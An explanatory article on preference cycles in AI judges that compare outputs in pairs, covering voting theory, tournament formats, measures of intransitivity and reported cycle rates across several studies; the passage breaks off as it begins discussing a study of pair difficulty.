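# Preference cycles in AI judges and how the tournament format decides which output wins

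## What is a preference cycle, and why does it make the tournament format matter?

A preference cycle occurs when someone who compares options two at a time prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Voting theorists have studied such cycles since the eighteenth century, mostly in electorates. They now also appear in artificial intelligence, because developers use large language models to judge other models' outputs, often by showing the judge two outputs and asking which is better.

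*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) calls this pairwise judging, as opposed to pointwise judging (one output at a time, usually with a score) and listwise judging (a whole list at once). The candidates are the outputs being compared, or the models that wrote them. A verdict is the judge's answer to one comparison.

A judge that gives every output a single score can't produce a cycle, because numbers have an order. But scores are often too coarse to pick a winner. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had a judge score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. The two responses got the same score in 67% of pairs, and choosing by score captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over picking at random. In a separate test with two responses per prompt, asking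 the judge to compare them directly raised that share from 21.1% to 61.2%. This is a good reason to ask for verdicts when picking a winner, even though doing so risks cycles.

AI judges pick winners in three main settings, one of which is the model leaderboard. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a test called AA-Briefcase, with 91 tasks drawn from simulated office projects. For part of the grade, a judge compares two models' submissions for the same task and returns a preference or a tie, and these verdicts are used to calculate a rating that ranks the models. Other leaderboards make fewer comparisons by testing every model against a single fixed opponent. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) points out that this shortcut depends on the judge having no preference cycles.

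Another setting is best-of-n selection, in which a model generates n outputs for one task and the system keeps the one the judge prefers. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) run this selection as an elimination tournament between candidate solutions.

An AI judge's verdicts can also replace human preferences in training, steering a model towards the kind of output the judge favours. The usual reward model in such training gives each output one number, so it puts the outputs in some order and cannot reproduce a cycle in the verdicts it learns from.

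### Why no ranking fits a cycle

Verdicts are transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. In a cycle, three or more candidates each beat the next, and the last beats the first. Ties can break transitivity too. For example, X may tie with Y, and Y with Z, while X beats Z. *TrustJudge* (2025) counts these contradictions separately from cycles, which is useful because a violation caused by ties, unlike a cycle, may leave an obvious favourite (here X).

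If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no ranking of the three candidates can agree with every verdict, because whichever candidate comes first has lost to one ranked below it. Of the six possible rankings, ABC, BCA and CAB each agree with two of the three verdicts, and the other three agree with only one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* says that a human voter with cyclic preferences does not actually support any option, because the voter strictly prefers some other option to each one. Condorcet, the French mathematician who founded much of voting theory, held that an election should ignore such voters, but that is little help to a developer who has only one judge.

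A Condorcet winner is a candidate that wins a majority of verdicts against every other candidate. There can be at most one, and there is none when a cycle sits at the top of the field. The top cycle is the smallest set of candidates whose members all beat every candidate outside it. If a Condorcet winner exists, it is the only member of the top cycle. Otherwise, leaving ties aside, the top cycle has at least three members, and the majority verdicts can narrow the field to this group but give no obvious way to choose among its members.

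A cycle below the top output does less harm. Suppose A beats every other output, but B beats C, C beats D, and D beats B. A leaderboard then has no clear second place, but best-of-n selection is unaffected because it needs only the winner.

### Three levels at which a cycle can arise

The simplest preference cycle involves one judge and one prompt. The judge compares three answers, two at a time, and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates from 4.7% to 15.3% for three judges comparing long answers to questions. A cycle at this level is an inconsistency in the judge itself.

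A panel of judges can produce a cycle even if every member is consistent, which is known as Condorcet's paradox. Three judges rank three candidates as follows.

| Judge | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Judges 1 and 3 rank A above B, judges 1 and 2 rank B above C, and judges 2 and 3 rank C above A. These two-to-one majorities form a cycle, although no single judge's ranking is cyclic.

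McGarvey proved in 1953 that voters with consistent rankings can produce any pattern of majorities, not just the one in the table. *Tournament Solutions*, by Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein, gives the proof. The construction adds two voters for each desired result, such as "A beats B". One ranks A first, B second, and the rest in some order. The other ranks the rest in the reverse order, then A, then B. Both voters rank A above B, and they cancel out on every other pair. Repeating this for each pair produces the desired pattern with at most m(m − 1) voters for m candidates.

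Panels are common in practice. *Who can we trust?* (2026) combines several model judges and estimates how reliable each one is. Guan and Du decide each match by a vote among several verifiers, each of which checks one aspect of the solution. Artificial Analysis uses three judges from different companies and draws one of them for each pairwise comparison. With the preferences in the table above, this draw can produce a cycle on a single task. If judge 1 is drawn for A against B, judge 2 for B against C, and judge 3 for C against A, then A, B and C win one match each.

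The remaining level is the average over many prompts, which a model leaderboard reports. Here each prompt counts as one vote. If the three rows of the table are a coding prompt, a history prompt and a poetry prompt, all read by one consistent judge, the models' overall records form a cycle. No individual verdict is wrong. The models are good at different things, and "better overall" has no fixed meaning until someone decides how to weigh the prompts.

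Averaging can also remove cycles. Xu and colleagues, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, found intransitive verdicts on some individual instructions for every trio of models they examined closely. When they averaged the verdicts over all the instructions, with each pair judged in both orders, no strict cycles remained among 20 models. They attribute this to the transitive instructions far outnumbering the intransitive ones. Cycle counts for individual prompts and for averaged verdicts are therefore poor guides to each other. A judge can produce a leaderboard without cycles and still have cyclic preferences on particular prompts, which is the level at which best-of-n selection works.

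The levels are less separate than this suggests, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly gave seven models the same pairs, varying the wording and the order of presentation. In dilemmas about a runaway car, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Random noise around a single ranking could not explain the cycles they found. A mixture of several rankings, each internally consistent, often predicted the choices better. If so, a single judge behaves like a panel, and its cycles arise as they do in Condorcet's paradox. Chawla and colleagues claim only that the choices look as if several rankings produced them, and leave the mechanism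 open.

### What a format adds

A tournament format determines which pairs of outputs the judge compares and how its verdicts are combined into a result. Most tournaments use one of four formats.

In a round-robin, the judge compares every pair, which takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n candidates. A scoring rule must then pick a winner from the results, for instance by counting the opponents each candidate beats (the Copeland score) or by adding up the share of verdicts it wins against each opponent (the Borda score).

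In a knockout, the loser of each match drops out, so n candidates need only n − 1 matches. The bracket sets who plays whom, and many pairs never meet. In *Tournaments in Computational Social Choice*, Suksompong therefore asks whether an organiser could make their preferred candidate win just by choosing the bracket.

A Swiss tournament runs for a fixed number of rounds, pairs candidates with similar records in each round, and eliminates nobody. Xu and colleagues adapted this format to leaderboards, so that placing a new model among M models takes about log₂ M match-ups instead of the M − 1 that a round-robin takes.

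An Elo rating is an estimate of a player's strength. After each game, it changes in proportion to the difference between the actual result and the result predicted from the two players' ratings. On the usual scale, a player with a 400-point lead is expected to win about ten games in eleven.

If there is a Condorcet winner and the verdicts are stable, some of this choice stops mattering. A knockout, for example, must end with the Condorcet winner whatever the bracket, since that candidate never loses a match. (The Borda score can still pass over a Condorcet winner, because it counts margins as well as wins.)

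A cycle removes even that guarantee. Brandt and colleagues note that any rule that depends only on who beats whom, and treats the candidates alike, must select all three members of a three-way cycle. The cycle is symmetric, so renaming A as B, B as C and C as A leaves the pattern of wins unchanged, and the pattern gives no basis for favouring one candidate over another. To produce a single winner, a format has to use something else, such as the size of the margins, the order of the matches, or a coin toss.

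In a knockout with three candidates, one sits out the first match and then plays the winner. Suppose again that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If C sits out, A beats B and then loses to C. If A sits out, B beats C and then loses to A. If B sits out, C beats A and then loses to B. The judge's preferences are the same under all three schedules, but the candidate that sits out the first match always wins the tournament.

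### An example with four candidates

Real verdicts come with margins, which create more ways for different formats to lead to different winners. The table below shows win shares for four candidates. Each share is the fraction of verdicts between two candidates that favor the one named at the start of the row.

| | against A | against B | against C | against D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
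| B | 0.45 | – | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.45 | – | 0.45 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 | – |

There are two three-way cycles. In the first, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. In the second, A beats D, D beats C, and C beats A. Both include C's 0.95 win over A, which is the only lopsided result in the table, and every other majority is 0.55. There is no Condorcet winner, since each candidate loses to at least one other. The top cycle includes all four candidates, because A beats B, B beats D, D beats C, and C beats A.

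Could consistent judges have produced this table? By McGarvey's theorem they could have produced the pattern of wins, and twelve of them would be enough. The shares are another matter. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, use a test that any mixture of consistent rankings must pass. Write P(AB) for A's win share against B. Then

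P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) ≤ 1

for every three candidates. This is the two-out-of-three ceiling again. A single ranking agrees with at most two of the verdicts in a cycle, so a mixture of rankings agrees with at most two on average. The three judges in Condorcet's paradox sit exactly on the limit, at 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. The four-candidate example gives 0.55 + 0.55 − 0.05 = 1.05, and fails. The trio A, D, C fails by the same amount.

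The excess means that some of the circularity must come from the judge itself. If the shares are counts over 100 prompts, with one verdict per pair on each prompt and no ties, then 55 + 55 + 95 = 205 verdicts follow the cycle from A to B to C and back to A. A prompt on which the judge is consistent contributes at most two of these verdicts, so 100 consistent prompts would contribute at most 200. A prompt on which the judge completes the full cycle contributes three, so there must be at least five such prompts. Some of the circularity may also come from averaging over prompts that favour different candidates.

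A format that counts wins treats C's lopsided win over A like any other win. One that adds up shares gives it far more weight than a win with a 0.55 share, and a knockout may never pair A with C. The winner will therefore depend on the format.

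## How is intransitivity in a judge measured?

The standard measure counts the triples of candidates that form a cycle when a judge compares every pair without ties. Kendall and Babington Smith proposed it in 1940 to check how reliable human judges were, and *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models.

Longer cycles don't need to be counted separately, because each contains a cycle of three. In the four-candidate example, A also beats D, so removing B from the cycle A, B, D, C leaves the cycle A, D, C. If D had beaten A instead, A, B and D would have formed a cycle. In any longer cycle, a verdict between two candidates that aren't next to each other gives a shorter cycle in the same way.

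### Counting cyclic triples

Let s_i be the number of opponents that candidate i beats. In a transitive triple, exactly one candidate beats both of the others. In a cyclic triple, each candidate beats one. So a candidate that beats s_i opponents is the top of C(s_i,2) transitive triples, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Subtracting these from the total number of triples gives the number of cyclic ones:

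T = C(n,3) − Σ C(s_i,2)

In the example, A and B each beat two opponents, while C and D each beat one. There are four triples, and the sum is 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2, so T = 4 − 2 = 2, which matches the two cycles found earlier.

T is largest when every candidate wins about half of its comparisons. Its maximum, T_max, is n(n² − 1)/24 for an odd number of candidates and n(n² − 4)/24 for an even number. The coefficient of consistency is

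ζ = 1 − T/T_max

which is 1 when there are no cycles and 0 when there are as many as possible. With four candidates, T_max = 4 × 12/24 = 2, so the example has ζ = 0. No four-candidate table is more cyclic.

The count may overstate the problem because it ignores margins. Five of the six majorities in the example are 0.55. If each share came from 100 independent verdicts, its standard error would be about 0.05, and a judge picking at random would reach 0.55 or more almost one time in five. It would take about 400 verdicts per pair to put a share of 0.55 two standard errors above one half.

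### What chance alone produces

The three pairwise verdicts on a triple of candidates can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, one in each direction. So a judge that flips a coin for every verdict makes a quarter of all triples cyclic on average. Unlike other measures, this fraction does not depend on the number of candidates.

| Candidates | Triples that are cyclic | Chance of at least one cycle | Average ζ |
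|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 25% | 62.5% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 25% | 88% | 0.50 |
| 8 | 25% | over 99.9% | 0.30 |
| 30 | 25% | almost 100% | 0.09 |

With eight candidates, then, a ζ of 0.3 does not show that a judge is consistent. An absence of cycles can also mislead when there are few triples. Luo and Liu (2026), in *Likelihood-Free Significant Rankability Test through Hodge Projection*, consider triples that share one candidate but no others. If the judge decides by coin flip, each of these triples is transitive with probability 3/4, so the probability of seeing no cycles falls below 5% only when there are at least 11 triples.

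A judge whose underlying preferences form a consistent ranking also produces cycles if it makes mistakes. Suppose it ranks A above B above C, but each verdict is independently wrong with probability ε. A cycle appears if only the verdict on A and C is wrong, which has probability ε(1 − ε)², or if that verdict is right and the other two are wrong, which has probability ε²(1 − ε). The total is ε(1 − ε), so a judge that errs on 4% of its verdicts would produce cycles in about 3.8% of triples.

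A cycle rate means little unless it is compared with the rate that noise would produce. One way to check whether a cycle is noise is to repeat the comparisons. *Voting with the Graph* (2025), which filters cyclic verdicts out of training data, assumes that most cycles are noise, but suggests that if the same cycle recurs across samples, that is a sign that it is not. If every verdict were a coin flip, three outputs would form the same cycle in two separate runs only 1 time in 32. The repeats need to vary something, such as the wording or the order of presentation, because a deterministic model will also repeat its mistakes.

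Chawla and colleagues tested whether noise around a single ranking could explain the intransitivity by measuring how far verdicts fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, if A wins at least half of its verdicts against B, and B wins at least half against C, then A's win share against C is at least as large as the larger of those two shares. Any judge that gives each candidate a fixed score, adds independent noise of the same kind to every score, and picks the higher total satisfies the condition. They averaged the shortfall across triples, then fitted a curve that converts gaps in Borda score into win shares and simulated verdicts from it. The simulated shortfalls were smaller than the real ones in nearly every combination of model and task. The excess remained when they held the prompt wording and presentation order fixed, so changes in wording or order don't explain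 it.

Their statistic isn't a cycle rate, though, because a shortfall can occur without a cycle. If A wins 0.8 of its verdicts against B, B wins 0.7 against C, and A wins 0.6 against C, the shortfall is 0.2, but the ranking A, B, C still matches the majority verdict for every pair. A cycle violates a weaker condition, which requires only that A win at least half of its verdicts against C. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) uses this condition to define when a set of win probabilities is compatible with a ranking.

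### Counting prompts or candidates instead of triples

Some studies report the share of prompts with at least one cycle, which is usually much larger than the share of triples that are cyclic. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents, which gives 56 triples per document. When Llama 3.1 70B judged coherence, only 0.8% of triples were cyclic, but a third of the documents had at least one cycle. If cycles fell on triples at random at that rate, about 36% of documents would have at least one, so the share of documents adds little to the share of triples for this judge. Gupta and Kumar, however, see the low average as hiding widespread inconsistency.

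Mistral Small's cycles cluster in certain documents. If the 4.1% of triples that were cyclic had been scattered at random, about 90% of documents would have had at least one cycle, but only half did. In the worst document, 17 of the 56 triples were cyclic. A judge choosing by coin flip would average 14, with a standard deviation of about 3, so Mistral Small may have had no real preference among those summaries. Gupta and Kumar call the pattern "not random noise" in one place and "sparse noise" in another, and they don't fit a noise model that could show which description is right. The clustering alone can't show this, because a noisy judge would also make more mistakes on documents whose summaries are close in quality.

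The share also depends on the number of candidates per prompt, as the coin-flip table shows. *TrustJudge* reports the share of sets of four or five outputs that contain at least one violation, so its figures for the two set sizes can't be compared with each other or with a rate per triple.

*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) represents each verdict as an arrow between two candidates and finds the strongly connected components, which are groups where every member can reach every other by following the arrows. Its measure of intransitivity is the share of candidates in components of three or more, excluding groups where everyone ties. If there are no ties and no Condorcet winner, the top cycle is one of these components. In the four-candidate example, the top cycle contains everyone, so the share is 100%.

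A single verdict can raise this measure to its maximum. If seven candidates are in a perfect ranking and only the verdict between the best and the worst is reversed, five of the 35 triples become cyclic and ζ falls to 0.64, but all seven candidates now belong to one component. The measure is therefore useful for finding which candidates might be in a cycle, but it is a poor guide to how inconsistent the judge is.

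### Strict cycles and violations caused by ties

A judge that gives each answer a single consistent score can still violate transitivity through ties, although it cannot produce a strict cycle such as A, B, C in the four-candidate example. Suppose the scores are 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8, and the judge declares a tie whenever two scores differ by less than 0.5. The middle answer then ties with both others, but the best answer beats the worst.

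Ties also arise from the way researchers collect verdicts. Many ask the judge about each pair twice, swapping the order, and record a tie if the answer changes. *TrustJudge* does this in its baseline and finds that most of the violations involve ties. Yu and colleagues draw such a tie as an arrow in both directions. A tie between the top and bottom of a ranking of seven then puts all seven candidates in one component, as the reversed verdict above did, even though there is no strict cycle.

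When ties are allowed, three comparisons have 27 possible outcomes. Of these, 13 fit a ranking (possibly with ties) and 14 do not, but just two of the 14 are strict cycles. A judge that picked win, tie or loss at random would therefore violate transitivity on 52% of triples and produce a strict cycle on 7%. *TrustJudge* calls a triple "circular" if A beats B, B beats C and A only ties with C, although this is not a strict cycle because neither B nor C beats A.

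Whether two outputs tie may depend on a cut-off the researcher chose. Xu and colleagues counted a tie when the probability the judge gave to an answer was from 0.475 to 0.525. With this band, GPT-3.5-Turbo violated transitivity on more than a fifth of prompts. Without it, the rate was at most 2% for every trio of models they tested. They keep the band because they regard ties as a sign that the judge is unsure. That is reasonable to measure, but it is closer to indecision than to cyclic preference.

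### Measures that use margins

Other measures, such as the soft non-transitivity deviation (SNTD) of Xu and colleagues, take the size of each majority into account. SNTD is based on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each candidate one strength and derives win probabilities from differences in strength. Under that model, the logarithms of the odds add up, so two of the probabilities in a trio determine the third. SNTD predicts each of the three probabilities from the other two and averages the gaps between predicted and actual values, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between two probability distributions.

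If the shares in the running example were a judge's probabilities for a single prompt, A would beat B and B would beat C with probability 0.55 each. Bradley–Terry would then predict about 0.60 for A against C. The actual figure is 0.05, a large deviation. But SNTD can be above zero without a cycle. A judge that prefers A to B, B to C and A to C with probability 0.9 each time is transitive, yet the model predicts 0.988 for A against C. A high SNTD therefore shows a poor fit to Bradley–Terry, but not necessarily a cycle.

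A Hodge decomposition divides the margins into a part that scores can explain and a part that runs in cycles. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008), by Jiang, Lim, Yao and Ye, brought the method to ranking. It works as follows:

1. Turn each win share into a margin by doubling it and subtracting 1, so that 0.95 becomes 0.9 and 0.55 becomes 0.1.
2. Give each candidate a score, choosing the scores so that their differences come as close as possible to the margins, by least squares.
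3. Subtract the fitted differences from the margins. What remains is the cyclic part.

If the judge has compared every pair equally often, a candidate's score is the sum of its margins divided by n, and it puts the candidates in the same order as the Borda score. In the example, A's margins are 0.1, −0.9 and 0.1, which gives a score of −0.175. C's score is 0.175. The scores therefore predict that C beats A by 0.35, when the real margin is 0.9. Over all six pairs, the squared margins add up to 0.86 and the squared fitted differences to 0.25. Scores explain 29% of the total, and the other 71% is cyclic. (If some pairs are missing, part of the remainder may consist of longer loops that no fully compared triple can account for.)

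These percentages also need a baseline. Luo and Liu keep the size of every margin, randomize its direction, and check how often the resulting explained share is at least as large as the real one. With four candidates, random directions explain 50% on average, so the example fits a ranking less well than random directions do on average. For eight LLaMA-family models rated by people on Chatbot Arena, the explained share was 80%, compared with 26% for random directions, and none of 199,999 random draws reached the real share. The test looks for evidence of a ranking rather than cycles, and Luo and Liu warn that failing to find a ranking is inconclusive.

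The name "cyclic part" can also mislead, because this part can be nonzero even when there is no cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, all with the full margin of 1, no scores fit exactly, because A's lead over C would have to be the sum of the other two. Luo and Liu calculate that scores explain 8/9 of such a triple. For a perfect ranking with all-or-nothing margins, the share falls towards 2/3 as the number of candidates grows. On complete tables of wins and losses, the explained share is a rescaling of T, so the method adds no information beyond ζ. The method is useful when margins vary or comparisons are missing.

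### Consistency within a run and agreement between runs

All these measures describe one set of verdicts. Pokharel and colleagues argue that whether another set would produce the same ranking is a separate question. If a judge's verdicts in each run matched a new random ranking, ζ would be 1 every time, but the rankings would differ between runs. A judge that gave the same cyclic verdicts in every run would have a low ζ despite perfect agreement between runs.

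They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. The judges, three small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each, compared people to decide who should have priority among those seeking homeless services in St. Louis (325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people) and among 500 emergency patients from a Boston hospital.

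Each run used a random 40% of the pairs. About 6% of triples still have all three verdicts. For the 500 patients, that is more than a million triples, which is enough to estimate ζ well. The table gives ζ and then τ for three of the four groups.

| | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 distilled 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeless youth | 0.917 / 0.923 | 0.851 / 0.887 | 0.839 / 0.925 |
| Homeless families | 0.867 / 0.880 | 0.815 / 0.885 | 0.793 / 0.930 |
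| Emergency patients | 0.900 / 0.895 | 0.839 / 0.896 | 0.819 / 0.897 |

For the single adults, Llama again had the highest ζ and Qwen the highest τ. No model was best on both measures in any group.

Qwen and Llama differ clearly in ζ, but often not in agreement. Qwen's agreement is higher by about 0.001 for the young people and 0.002 for the emergency patients, and each figure comes from one pair of runs. Of the three groups in the table, only the families show a noticeable trade-off between ζ and agreement.

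Agreement between runs also depends heavily on which pairs each run included. In a simulation with 30 candidates, Pokharel and colleagues kept the underlying verdicts fixed and varied only the share of pairs each run used. Agreement rose from about 0.55 with a fifth of the pairs to 1 with all of them, while the estimate of ζ stayed level. They therefore recommend collecting more comparisons when agreement is low but ζ is high. More comparisons won't make the judge consistent if ζ is low.

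Pokharel and colleagues also conclude that the models' errors don't depend on the gap between candidates in the way their noise model requires, but the evidence doesn't support this. The noise model spaces the candidates equally in strength and uses the Bradley–Terry curve for win probabilities. As the field grows, most pairs are far apart and upsets between them become extremely rare, so nearly all cycles involve close neighbours. The expected number of cycles grows in proportion to n, while the number of triples grows with n³, so the cycle rate r falls as 1/n² and ζ approaches 1. In the real data, r stayed roughly constant as n increased, which would put ζ close to 1 − 4r in a large field.

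But the researchers varied n by drawing random subsets, from 10% to 77.5% of each pool. Every triple in the pool is equally likely to land in a subset, so the expected cycle rate is the same at every size for any judge. Verdicts simulated from their own noise model would also show a constant rate. Neighbours in a random 50 of 500 equally spaced candidates are, on average, ten times as far apart as neighbours in the full pool, so the subset is very different from a field of 50 at the original spacing. The separate 30-candidate tournaments have the same problem, since the researchers chose those candidates to mirror the pool.

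Adding new cases might not settle it either. More patients from the same hospital would mostly fill in the existing range of urgency, so under Bradley–Terry the cycle rate would stay about the same. The simulations by Negahban and colleagues, which Pokharel and colleagues cite as a precedent, do shrink the spacing as n grows. If a judge had the same error rate on every pair, its cycle rate would also stay constant, at the ε(1 − ε) derived above.

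A better test would check where the cycles occur. If this kind of noise causes them, they should be concentrated among candidates with similar ranks and almost absent among candidates whose ranks are far apart. Pokharel and colleagues have already collected the verdicts needed to check this.

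## How often do model judges produce cycles?

Published rates range from 0% to 68%, mainly because the studies count different things. Studies that count strict cycles as a share of triples mostly report rates below 5%. The higher figures usually come from counting ties as violations, or from counting every prompt or candidate affected by a violation.

### One set of verdicts, three rates

Yu and colleagues credit Xu and colleagues with first identifying preference cycles in model judges. Xu and colleagues' 2025 study used the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a test that ranks models by comparing their answers with those of one fixed model. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compared pairs of answers within four groups of three models, which ranged from models far apart in strength to models of similar strength. Each judge saw each pair twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the probabilities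 it gave to each answer.

GPT-4-Turbo violated transitivity on 4.0% to 8.4% of instructions, depending on the trio, and GPT-3.5-Turbo on 20.9% to 22.9%. Xu and colleagues conclude that the weaker judge is less transitive. But these rates treat a probability close to one half as a tie, and violations involving ties account for the difference between the judges. Over all four trios, GPT-4-Turbo had 180 violations and GPT-3.5-Turbo had 705, out of 3,220 chances each. Without the near-ties, GPT-4-Turbo produced 43 cycles (0.2% to 2.9% per trio) and GPT-3.5-Turbo produced 42 (0.2% to 2.0%).

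GPT-3.5-Turbo is a less reliable judge than its equal cycle count suggests. On more than 96% of instructions, swapping the order of the answers reversed at least one of its three preferences. Averaging the two orders leaves it close to indifferent, and Xu and colleagues suspect that fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, then decide which answer it prefers. Such biases could keep cycles rare, since a judge that always chose the longer answer would never produce one.

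For the trio of close rivals, the violation rate depends heavily on what counts as a violation. GPT-4-Turbo violated transitivity on 68 of the 805 instructions (8.4%) counting near-ties, and on 23 (2.9%) without them. On 217 instructions, all three of its preferences were the same in both presentation orders, and only one of these instructions (0.5%) was among the 23 with cycles.

The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of judge. When GPT-4-Turbo had to write out its reasoning before comparing the close rivals, the number of cycles without near-ties rose from 23 to 47. A prompt that combined reasoning with a checklist and permission to declare a tie raised the rate with near-ties from 8.4% to 24.0%, higher than any of GPT-3.5-Turbo's rates with the standard prompt.

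The 20 models formed no strict cycles when verdicts were averaged over all the instructions, partly because each comparison was repeated. When Xu and colleagues kept one of the four readings for each comparison, chosen at random, a cycle appeared: Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. A leaderboard based on one reading per comparison may therefore contain cycles that repeated readings would remove.

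### Cycles per triple and cycles per prompt

Three answers per instruction form only one triple that can be cyclic, whereas the eight summaries per document that Gupta and Kumar used form 56. Their judges had to choose the better of two summaries on coherence, consistency, fluency or relevance, and could answer only A or B. The 40,320 calls are exactly enough to ask every question three times with each pair in one order, so position bias could have affected any verdict.

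Between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples were cyclic for coherence, depending on the judge, and the rates for the other three qualities fell in the same range. But a third to a half of the documents had at least one cycle on coherence, and two thirds did when Llama 3.1 70B judged fluency.

The two sets of figures are compatible because the cycles are concentrated in fewer documents than if they were scattered at random. The earlier comparison showed this for two judges on coherence, and it holds for all 16 combinations of judge and quality. For example, Llama's cycles on fluency appear in 67% of documents, but random scattering would have put them in about 85%.

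The share is lower because cycles cluster in the same documents. Some clustering is unavoidable, because one mistake can create several cycles in a document. In an otherwise perfect ranking, reversing the verdict between two candidates k places apart makes k − 1 triples cyclic. One mistake can't explain Mistral Small's worst document, which had a cycle rate of 30.4%, above the coin-flip average. That document accounts for about a quarter of the judge's cycles on coherence.

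The share of documents with a cycle overstates how often cycles prevent a clear winner. If only one of a document's 56 triples is cyclic, the other five summaries each rank clearly above or below the three in the cycle. The cycle can then sit in any of six positions in the ranking, and only the top one leaves the document without a Condorcet winner. Most of the documents with cycles in Llama's coherence verdicts have just one cyclic triple, since ten documents share about 13 and none has more than two. Gupta and Kumar don't report how often a cycle involved the best summary, which the designer of a best-of-n system would need to know.

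*LFQA-HP-1M* reports higher cycle rates for answers to questions that need a long explanation: 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If a judge compares A with B and then B with C, and B wins both, no verdict between A and C can complete a cycle. *LFQA-HP-1M* classes such triples as "not testable" and may exclude them from the total. Because they are all transitive, excluding them would raise the cycle rate.

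The effect could be large. The following estimates assume that B is equally likely to be the best, middle or worst of a transitive triple. If the calculation leaves out the triples in which B is best, the reported figures correspond to 3.2%, 8.5% and 10.7% of all triples. If it also leaves out those in which B is worst, where the third verdict is equally irrelevant, they correspond to 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7%, which would be close to Gupta and Kumar's results. *LFQA-HP-1M* doesn't give the number of triples, so it is hard to say how much of the gap between the three judges is due to chance.

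The small open models that Pokharel and colleagues used to prioritise patients and people seeking housing produced cycles at similar rates. With hundreds of candidates, the cycle rate is about (1 − ζ)/4, so the ζ values of 0.79 to 0.92 in the earlier table mean that roughly 2% to 5% of triples are cycles.

### What happens to verdicts that change with the order

A judge often picks a different winner when two outputs swap places. Researchers can exclude these pairs, count them as ties, or average the judge's probabilities over both orders, and this choice strongly affects the cycle rate.

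In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarize 200 recent science articles from the *Guardian*, each to about a tenth of the article's length. Four judges compared pairs of summaries in both orders, with the article either before or after them in the prompt. This gave eight combinations of judge and layout, with 800 triples of summaries in each. The study counted a triple only if the same summary won in both orders for all three pairs.

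For each of the eight combinations, between 117 and 365 of the 800 triples passed this check. At most 1.7% of the passing triples in any combination were cyclic, and four combinations had no cycles. In total, 13 of the 2,032 passing triples were cyclic.

The filter alone doesn't explain the low rate of cycles. A judge that flipped coins would pass the check on one triple in eight, or about 100 out of 800, and a quarter of those would be cyclic. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 passed the check on 117 triples, close to the coin-flip number. None of them were cyclic, but coin flips would have produced about 29 cycles. The verdicts that stayed the same when the order changed must therefore reflect something about the summaries.

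However, the filter also removes the triples that are most likely to be cyclic. In the same layout, DeepSeek-V3.1's choice followed position rather than content on 53% of pairs. If a system asks only once about such a pair, in random order, the answer is a coin flip. When two of the three verdicts in a triple are coin flips, the triple is cyclic a quarter of the time. Zarei and colleagues also give the cycles as a share of all 800 triples, at most 0.75%, which they call a lower bound. A system that asks once per pair could have a much higher rate.

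Yu and colleagues keep the reversed pairs and record them as ties. For Qwen2.5-Max, they report that 67.96% of answers were in the non-transitive components described earlier, averaged over five sets of questions. Seven models answered each question, so this amounts to almost five of the seven answers on average.

A single tie can put all seven answers in one component, so the 68% figure isn't the share of triples that were cyclic. The measure can still show differences between judges on the same test. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, averaged 81.5%.

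Recording a reversal as a tie can also discard a real preference. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared combining the verdicts from the two orders with averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders before taking a verdict. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with a known better answer, averaging first raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 56.7% to 73.1%, with ties earning half a point. The two methods can differ only where the orders disagree, so the judge's probabilities on those pairs still contained useful information. Averaging probabilities, as Xu and colleagues did, might therefore turn some of the ties in Yu and colleagues' data into wins.

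### Can an inconsistent judge still rank well?

In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) argue that researchers should worry less about these inconsistencies. They had six judges compare pairs of texts that people had already rated, choosing the easier for students from a set of 200 school reading passages and the better from a set of 200 student essays. The judges were a smaller and a larger model from each of three families: GPT-5.4 nano and mini, Ministral 3 3B and 14B, and Gemma 3 4B and 12B. Each judge saw every selected pair in both orders, and the result counted as a tie if the judge's choice changed with the order.

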